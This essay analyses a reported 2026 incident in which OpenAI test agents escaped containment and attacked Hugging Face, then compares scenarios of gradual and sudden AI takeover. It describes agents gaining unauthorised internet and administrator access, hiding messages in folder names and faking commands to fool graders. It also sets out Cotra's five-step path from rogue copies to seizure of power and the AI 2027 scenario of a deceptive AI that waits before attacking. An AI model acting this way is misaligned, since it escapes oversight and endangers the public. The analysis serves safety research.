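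Capable systems may also learn to misbehave only when they could get away with it. Suppose a company's systems have 100 flaws, 90 that show up in everyday use and ten that cause misbehaviour only when a system could get away with it. If developers fix the 90, everyday failures will stop and the developers may conclude that their systems are safe, although the ten most dangerous flaws remain.

A failure can also be too large to serve as a useful warning. An AI adviser might mislead a government into terrible decisions and destroy public trust in that government, or autonomous weapons might attack cities before anyone could stop them. People would then have strong reason to act, but their institutions would be weaker, so a less capable AI system could defeat them and each disaster could make the next one harder to contain.

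Still, people learn from repeated failures. Researchers get real cases to study, and legislators find it easier to pass laws once there are victims. Failures that keep coming back despite every repair are also a reason for caution. People can even learn from harmless failures if they hear about them. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

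Good records of small failures could preserve warnings that would otherwise be lost when people repair the failures successfully. But people may not act on records of small incidents. The leading companies did not report pausing training over rogue agents until after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two months after METR's report.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. Nine days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs that could have led it to act sooner.

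Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using a shared software store to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it, removed a shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

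The repair held for about a day. On 8 July agents reached the internet through a different flaw and built a new message board, this time putting their messages in folder names. OpenAI had closed particular routes without changing the behaviour that led agents to look for them. This is a small example of a patch that delayed a failure without preventing it, though nothing suggests the agents had been waiting for a better moment.

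The earlier failures may have made the later one more likely. The main model in the attack had trained while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI also found that models sometimes earned rewards in training after breaking into parts of their environment, which can reinforce that behavior. An AI system may learn from a failure during training that nobody notices.

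Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, after a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own computers. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents in another test had found keys left behind by the first group and used them to gain administrator access to a set of those computers. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

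OpenAI discovered what had happened because other agents broke into its own systems and the victim had gone public, both of which were partly luck.

### What the companies changed

On 20 July OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes broader changes announced on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

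OpenAI also began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors use a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work they watch. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

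OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, lists other, unfinished safeguards under the heading "Changes made". OpenAI was still developing a tool to shut down tests anywhere in the company, and a system to end a test automatically if staff didn't answer an alert. It was also deciding which kinds of behaviour would require a response from senior staff.

The first repairs soon proved incomplete. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) that the company had reduced the number of connections after July but kept some for logging, measurement and identity checks. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services,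 the agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them that gave limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced on 23 October that training had resumed under stricter containment. The company now trains these models without internet access and plans to keep them offline until it considers its safeguards good enough. Its test agents had also found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

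This is roughly how learning from small failures should work. OpenAI found a second escape, stopped, attacked its own defences and adopted a stricter rule. But it took more than three months after the July attack to adopt a fairly obvious precaution. Tests by today's agents also can't rule out weaknesses that only a more capable agent would find.

Other developers also checked their own systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. It blamed an outside evaluator's mistake in setting up the tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of a test. One company's disclosure led to several others, and some of these cases might otherwise have stayed unknown.

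### What outsiders were allowed to learn

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish its account or invite anyone to check it. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, but limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The investigators could not examine how training had produced that behaviour, or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion is the part of the story closest to a takeover of an AI company, and in September it still had no independent account.

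Before the investigation began, METR had asked for much more. It argued that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the researchers got six days.

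OpenAI's explanation of what caused the incident may well be right, but because of these limits outsiders can't test it, so they can't tell whether the company's repairs address those causes. Other companies know which security holes to close but have much less evidence about how to train agents that wouldn't look for them.

### What governments have done

On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September Amodei argued in an essay of the same title that companies must slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

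People in these positions could slow their own companies without a new law, and to some extent they did. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, which helps explain why the letter asked for government action. Some investors, however, complained that the leading companies wanted regulation to protect them from competitors.

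Politicians, prosecutors and companies responded in several ways.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Thirty House Democrats send OpenAI 23 questions | OpenAI replied, but their leader, Greg Casar, called the reply insufficient |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | A formal demand for information |
| 27 August | More than 100 companies call for joint defence against AI cyberattacks | No binding commitments |
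| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | None unless it becomes law |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | Can expose failings but cannot itself impose safeguards |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House | Voluntary commitments |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Depends on the courts |

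According to the Los Angeles Times, California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The early warnings in May and June could be very important to that claim. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to act on such warnings, even if Congress doesn't pass a law.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on the first ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must each set up an internal team to monitor the safety of their models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that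 control standards and board reviews have January deadlines.

These were still promises on 6 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The auditors' usefulness will also depend on what they can see. An auditor with six days and a narrow list of questions would face the same problems as the July investigators.

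### Whether so clear a warning will come again

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, doubts that people can count on another warning as clear as this one before it is too late. She wrote in August that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expected that within six months agents would be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. Such copies could begin to take over the company, a risk she has warned about, but she was not predicting a full AI takeover in that time.

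Cotra's 50% figure is a rough impression, but her reason for expecting less warning is more persuasive. The July agents worked hard to fool an automated grader but made little effort to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Most of these were small, fairly obvious trials, but agents that used the same skills to deceive people would be harder to catch. Cotra also worries that companies could cover up future incidents.

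Better monitoring makes warnings more likely. The systems that OpenAI has added since July should make a similar attack much easier to notice, and people were still finding and reporting escapes in September. Warnings will become rarer if agents get better at deceiving monitors faster than the monitors improve, but nobody has good measurements of either.

People may also have read too much into the July incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that they could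 reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

These are good reasons not to treat the July agents as conspirators against humanity, but weaker reasons to expect few further incidents. Anthropic's three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, support the idea that such intrusions are rare, but the UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, so the rate clearly depends on the test. Controls that cut the rate a hundredfold leave the number of incidents unchanged if companies run a hundred times as many agents, and the reduction doesn't apply to research models that run without those controls.

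The calmer reading mostly concerns the agents' motives, while Cotra worries about whether people would notice agents with worse motives. In July the agents left tens of thousands of readable messages, crashed the software they were using and attacked a company that publicly disclosed the attack, yet OpenAI still needed nine days to connect them to it. Agents that left fewer signs might have gone undetected for much longer.

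The response since then has been better than a pessimist might have expected. Companies gave up weeks of training and a lot of computing power, and they tightened security again when their first fixes failed. Governments mostly obtained promises. The damage was too small to test whether institutions could still respond after a real disaster.

All this began because an outside victim spoke up. OpenAI's agents had already made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, and had attacked the software service RubyGems about two months before attacking Hugging Face. Neither incident drew a public response at the time. The public learned of them only in September, after the Hugging Face attack had prompted researchers to investigate.

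## Does "gradual" describe the path or the ending?

Someone who calls an AI takeover gradual or sudden could be describing the takeover itself, its discovery, how fast AI improves, or how quickly people come to rely on it. Discovery can come long after the event. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems about four months before the public heard about it. Five quantities matter here, and each can change smoothly or jump.

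| Quantity | Example of a smooth change | Example of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Each model is slightly better than the last | A new training method brings years of progress at once |
| Dependence on AI | Companies automate one task at a time | An army moves all its units to one AI system |
| Human ability to recover | Staff slowly forget how to work without AI | The last manual control centre closes |
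| Power actually held | AI systems manage a growing share of money and machines | The systems that run the army stop obeying |
| Public recognition | Concern grows a little with each incident | A victim reveals an attack that nobody knew about |

Power actually held means who would win a conflict today, whoever has legal authority.

These quantities can change at different times. If regulators kept AI out of most jobs, capability could rise for years while dependence hardly changed. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, dependence could still grow for years as slower organisations adopted existing systems. A smooth change can also be very fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is almost the same height as the point a millimetre away, even though the face is steep.

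### A loss that stays hidden for three years

Suppose, for illustration, that AI does 20% of the work society can't do without, and that this share rises by five percentage points a year. Suppose also that people can regain control only while the share is below 60%.

| Year | Dependence on AI | Can people regain control? | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Yes | Useful machines |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | Useful machines |
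| 7 | 55% | Yes | Useful machines |
| 8 | 60% | No | Useful machines |
| 10 | 70% | No | Useful machines |
| 11 | 75% | No | A shock, and no way to recover |

The path is gradual, since dependence never rises by more than five percentage points in a year. The ending looks sudden because nothing seems wrong until the shock in year 11, but people passed the point of no return in year 8, three years before they discover the loss. A shock of the same size in year 6, with dependence at 50%, would have been a warning shot.

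Even if people can't regain control above 60% dependence, year 8 is a point of no return only if they also can't reduce that dependence, perhaps because AI systems block every attempt. If they could still decide in year 9 to cut it from 65% to 55%, year 8 would only be the start of a dangerous period, and the shock would make the loss of control permanent.

The threshold could also fall as people forget how to work without AI. If it falls by two points a year, dependence passes it in year 6. Freezing automation at 45% in year 5 would then delay the loss of control only until year 8, because the threshold would keep falling.

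### Why reversing the cause may not reverse the result

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small push sets off a large change that then sustains itself. Shallow lakes are one of the best-studied examples. When human activity adds nutrients to a clear lake, the lake often stays clear for a long time, then abruptly turns cloudy and loses most of its underwater plants.

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains that the plants help keep the water clear enough for them to grow. Once they are gone, fish stir up the mud and eat the tiny animals that would otherwise graze on the algae, so the water stays cloudy. For the plants to return, nutrients have to fall far below their level just before the collapse, a pattern known as hysteresis.

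Dependence on AI might behave in the same way. When nobody does a job by hand any more, schools stop teaching it and manufacturers stop making the old equipment, which makes AI harder to give up. Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal model for lakes and deserts that can also illustrate this:

rate of change of x = a − bx + r × x^p ÷ (x^p + h^p)

Here x is dependence on AI, a is outside pressure to automate, and b is how readily people take work back. The last term is the feedback by which dependence creates more dependence. Its full strength is r, it reaches half of that when x equals h, and it sets in more abruptly when p is larger. With b, r and h equal to 1 and p equal to 8, dependence settles at the following levels.

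| Pressure to automate | Dependence while pressure rises | Dependence while pressure falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

While pressure rises from 0.3 to 0.6, dependence rises almost in step with it. Dependence jumps when pressure passes 0.66. A government that noticed the jump and brought pressure back to 0.6 would reduce dependence only from 1.68 to 1.57. To undo the jump, it would have to bring pressure below about 0.39.

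The result depends on strong feedback. If r were less than about half its current value, dependence would rise and fall smoothly along the same path. Nobody has measured this feedback for AI, so the model shows only that a steady push can produce a sudden change that is hard to reverse.

Hysteresis also makes a change hard to reverse, but not impossible. Ecologists have restored cloudy lakes by temporarily removing most of the fish, provided that the nutrient level wasn't too high. Society could likewise rebuild lost skills at great expense. Passing a tipping point in dependence on AI would be irreversible only if something kept preventing recovery, as AI systems that resisted it would.

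### Whether people could see it coming

A system near a tipping point often looks normal. But Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), describe a sign that can appear beforehand, which is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Let α be the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement, and σ² the variance of the disturbances themselves. The system's own fluctuations then have this variance:

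σ² ÷ (1 − α²)

This is 1.3 times σ² when α is 0.5 and 5.3 times σ² when α is 0.9. A system that recovers slowly therefore also swings more widely, even if nobody deliberately disturbs it.

A hospital or power company could test this by switching off its AI for an hour every few months and timing how long staff need to get back to normal. If that time kept growing, the organisation would know before a real failure that its ability to recover was falling. But a large outside shock can cause a sudden change without any slowing beforehand, and recovery can also slow for other reasons.

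A good record of recovery can also mislead. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of Caribbean coral reefs. The reefs recovered from one tropical storm after another, and people thought they were very resilient until they collapsed in the 1980s. Fishing had removed many of the fish that ate algae, so the reefs depended on one species of sea urchin to eat it. When a disease killed most of the urchins, algae overgrew the coral.

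All these signs come from systems that don't try to hide anything. If staff can't run a hospital without AI, the drill will reveal it. But an influence-seeking AI system could cooperate in every drill and still resist when people needed to switch it off for good.

### Tracking the point of no return

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses the growth of world output. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people should track points of no return instead, because one could easily come before growth speeds up. Speeding up the whole economy requires new factories and cheap AI in many jobs. But a single AI system that costs $1 million a day to run might be able to become the power behind a political faction.

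Kokotajlo argues that an AI system only has to neutralise the people who oppose it, after which its position improves with time, so it might not need to win political power. At the time, he described those people as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. An AI system with a hidden flaw could neutralise them just by supporting the many respected people who already believed that its safety training had worked. This argument is weaker now that thousands of people inside and outside the AI companies, along with several state and national politicians, have publicly raised concerns. But these critics would also have to be able to stop AI development.

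He also cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until about 1850. People outside Europe had therefore lost much of their influence over the future long before anyone could have seen it in the growth figures. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and accepts that a point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up.

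Two of his hypothetical cases show that AI can take control without economic growth jumping first. In one, companies take years to put new technology to use, so AI takes control while growth is still about 3% a year, and growth then leaps to 300%. In the other, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. The AI persuades officials that their safeguards are good enough and soon passes the point of no return. Because the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, output grows smoothly enough to pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

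Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the first possible point of no return:

- smaller failures give people a chance to learn
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are worried about the risk
- many projects are near the front
- the world is already changing quickly and strangely

These conditions are closer to what people care about than output is, but they are harder to measure. The point of no return is even harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe that recovery has become impossible. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that could give AI systems or a faction control and finding a measure for each. A reader argued that an AI system with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably win by military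 force alone, so the point of no return would come well before that.

Some organisations already track part of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identifies two indicators of lost control in the Hugging Face attack: the agents acquired resources without permission, and they pursued a narrow goal far beyond what their developers intended. Both concern how AI systems behave, but tracking a point of no return also requires knowing how well people could manage without those systems.

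### Must there be a decisive moment?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh quotes this passage as typical of the view that AI catastrophes are abrupt and overwhelming.

But a decisive moment doesn't have to be dramatic. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* quotes another remark by Ord, who recommends focusing on the "time of action", when people can still do something, rather than on the time of the event itself. Ord's example is climate change, whose effects may arrive long after it is too late to prevent them. In the earlier illustration, the decisive moment in this sense is year 8, when nothing visible happens.

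Even so, control may sometimes be lost without any single decisive moment. Suppose the chance of regaining control starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point every month. Each month contributes equally to the loss, and the chance reaches zero after seven and a half years. There is still a last month in which recovery is possible, but the chance by then is only 1%, so acting in that month would hardly help. Ord's claim is true here only by definition.

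### From a hidden foothold to armed force

Cotra's warning after the July 2026 attack included a path from a covert foothold in an AI company to a takeover of the world. It has five steps:

1. AI agents keep copies of themselves running inside the company without permission.
2. The copies weaken the security and monitoring systems that should find them.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make those models serve its aims.
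4. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the group controls its operations and the development of its future AI.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the company's systems, and the group seizes power by force.

Cotra said the steps after the first were plausible. Capability has to keep rising, but it doesn't have to jump. Dependence rises first inside the company and then outside it. People probably lose the ability to recover in the third or fourth step, once the group controls the tools they would use to find and remove it. Outsiders would still see a successful company with popular products, and most wouldn't recognise the takeover until the fifth step.

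The third step may be the hardest. To make a stronger model serve their aims, the agents would have to solve an alignment problem that human researchers haven't solved. They might fail, and the new model might report them or pursue its own aims. People could also stop the sequence early, while an outside process can still shut the agents down, as one apparently did in July.

### A takeover that waits until it is safe

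The best-known detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In the "race" ending, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every mental task in December.

In September, researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower tells the newspapers in October, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The model then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's.

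By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps being helpful. "AI 2027" describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control.

Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries put AI in charge of new weapons and factories, and the factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The two AIs secretly agree to work together. In 2029 a joint system replaces them, and both governments believe it will serve everyone. In mid-2030 it kills most people within hours, using biological weapons it had already secretly spread.

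| Quantity | How it changes in the "race" ending |
|---|---|
| AI capability | Rises extremely fast through 2027 and keeps rising |
| Dependence on AI | Spreads from OpenBrain to the government, then to the army and industry |
| Human ability to recover | Has probably gone by the end of December 2027 |
| Power actually held | Passes to AI systems in 2028 and 2029 while human leaders keep their titles |
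| Public recognition | Peaks in October 2027, falls as life improves, and returns too late in 2030 |

The attack comes about two and a half years after people probably lost control. For most of that time, people recognize the danger less as it grows, because each quiet week gives them another reason to trust the AI. The system keeps waiting because more power makes its success more certain. An influence-seeking system may therefore wait even after defecting has a higher expected value than complying, if waiting has a higher expected value still.

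The ending doesn't depend much on the dates. In a November 2025 note, the authors said 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress in this period could plausibly be about five times slower. The nine months from March to December would then take nearly four years, which many people would call gradual, but the attack set for 2030 could be just as sudden when it came.

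*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives only one side the benefits of superhuman technology. If people also had far better tools, a biological attack would be much less certain to succeed. This is a strong objection to the final attack if people have AI systems that would help them, but in the race ending the American and Chinese systems have combined against them. Better defences would matter more if people had built them by 2027 and could operate them without those systems.

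The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind, which is closer to the real situation. With more competitors, there are more AI systems that might expose a takeover, but no company can slow down for long without losing its lead.

### The four views side by side

| View | Path | Ending | Point of no return |
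|---|---|---|---|
| Many AI systems defect together | Dependence grows gradually | Sudden, probably during a crisis | When people could no longer recover if the systems defected, perhaps years before they do |
| One actor pulls decisively ahead | A lead grows, slowly or at an increasing rate | Sudden if the leader uses its advantage | When nobody can catch up with the leader or stop it |
| Control erodes without a takeover | AI gradually replaces people | No final event | Possibly no identifiable moment |
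| Rivals and governments resist | AI improves gradually and fails in small ways | People keep control | Never reached |

All four views describe a gradual path. Only the view that control erodes also describes a gradual ending, and Kasirzadeh's related version ends in a sudden collapse. So readers can infer almost nothing from the word "gradual" alone about whether people would have time to respond at the end.

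### Whether the views are stages of one process

The four views seem to fit into one story. People first hand work to AI because it is useful, and lose influence as they do. One company or country then gains a lead, and most of the important systems come to depend on its models. Rivals and governments resist for a while, but when resistance becomes hopeless, the systems defect together.

The two detailed scenarios partly support this reading. In *AI 2027*, one company leads, humans slowly lose influence, resistance fails, and finally there is a coordinated takeover. Cotra's sequence also starts inside one company and ends with many agents seizing power.

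The difference between one actor and many systems may also be smaller than it looks. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. If all the copies of one model defected together, an observer could fairly call it either a mass defection or a takeover by one actor.

Astral Codex Ten gives a historical example of how a gradual loss of power can end in conquest. Native American leaders who were losing a civil war sometimes offered the British a foothold in return for military help, and their rivals then turned to the French. Many people could see that this was leading to conquest, but they couldn't coordinate well enough to stop it. The United States and China might similarly hand key functions to AI to keep up with each other. In this account, AI systems might rebel at some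 point, but they wouldn't have to, because their power would grow until human wishes no longer mattered.

Humans might then survive as a weak minority if AI systems with different aims found it useful to keep a common legal system that protected everyone. Kokotajlo put the chance of this working at about 5%. So even without a rebellion, people could end up depending on the goodwill of whoever held power.

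But the stages don't have to come in this order, and some may never happen. A company whose AI systems kept building better AI systems might gain a decisive advantage while most of the economy still ran without AI, so control wouldn't have to erode first. Erosion might also continue indefinitely without a rebellion if the AI systems already had everything they wanted or had no wish to rebel.

Solving the alignment problem would prevent a mass defection. Davidson and the supporters of the erosion view disagree about whether it would also keep control from eroding, and that disagreement remains even if all the stages are possible.

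The sharpest conflict is over whether recovering from failures will get easier or harder. People who expect successful resistance think each small failure will improve monitoring, security and law, making recovery easier. People who expect a mass defection think growing dependence on AI will outweigh those improvements. Both effects can be real, but only one can dominate at a given time. Measurements could in principle show which one does, but a finer definition of "gradual" wouldn't help.

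### What each ending asks of prevention

If many AI systems might defect together, people most need the ability to recover. Spare equipment and regular practice could raise the threshold in the illustration from 60% to 70%, which would move the point of no return from year 8 to year 10. People still couldn't survive the shock in year 11, when dependence is 75%. Backups give people more time, but they have to use it to limit further dependence. Backups also do little against slow erosion, because nothing fails, so nobody has a reason to use them.

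Variety can make a sudden ending less likely. Scheffer and colleagues (2012) find that a network of different, loosely linked parts tends to change gradually, because each part gives way at a different level of stress. Similar parts with tight links tend to resist change and then give way together. Tight links do help with small problems, as when the wider financial system rescues one bank, so cutting them would make such rescues harder. For AI, variety would mean using different models for power grids, banks and armies, with few channels between them.

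When Astral Codex Ten asked Kokotajlo about deliberately giving AI systems different values, he thought it might help a little, but only if a long chain of assumptions held. Different values also wouldn't stop the erosion of human control, since many different AI systems could replace people as thoroughly as one.

An amnesty could reveal the danger earlier. Astral Codex Ten describes one in which a company or government rewards misaligned AI systems that turn themselves in. Researchers could then look for the mistake in those systems' training and recall other copies of the same model. Kokotajlo worried mainly that people would break their promise of a reward, and that AI systems would expect this and stay silent. The amnesty would work only while the reward looked better to an AI system than its chances in a takeover, so people would have to set it up early.

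Limits on delegation help against the widest range of endings. They keep dependence on AI below the level at which a mass defection would succeed, and they ensure that institutions still need people to do some of the work and make some of the decisions. They could also interrupt Cotra's sequence at the third and fourth steps, if companies never let the same group of AI systems design its successors, monitor them and guard the company's computers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets Agent-4 do the company's most important research while also running its cybersecurity.

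These limits would do less to stop a leader that kept its best AI to itself, because such a leader doesn't need others to depend on it. Preventing that ending requires rules about secrecy and exclusive access, or rivals close enough to respond.

Delegation is also the hardest of these to limit, because anyone who delegates less may fall behind. A real committee would probably face the same pressure as the fictional one that votes to keep Agent-4.
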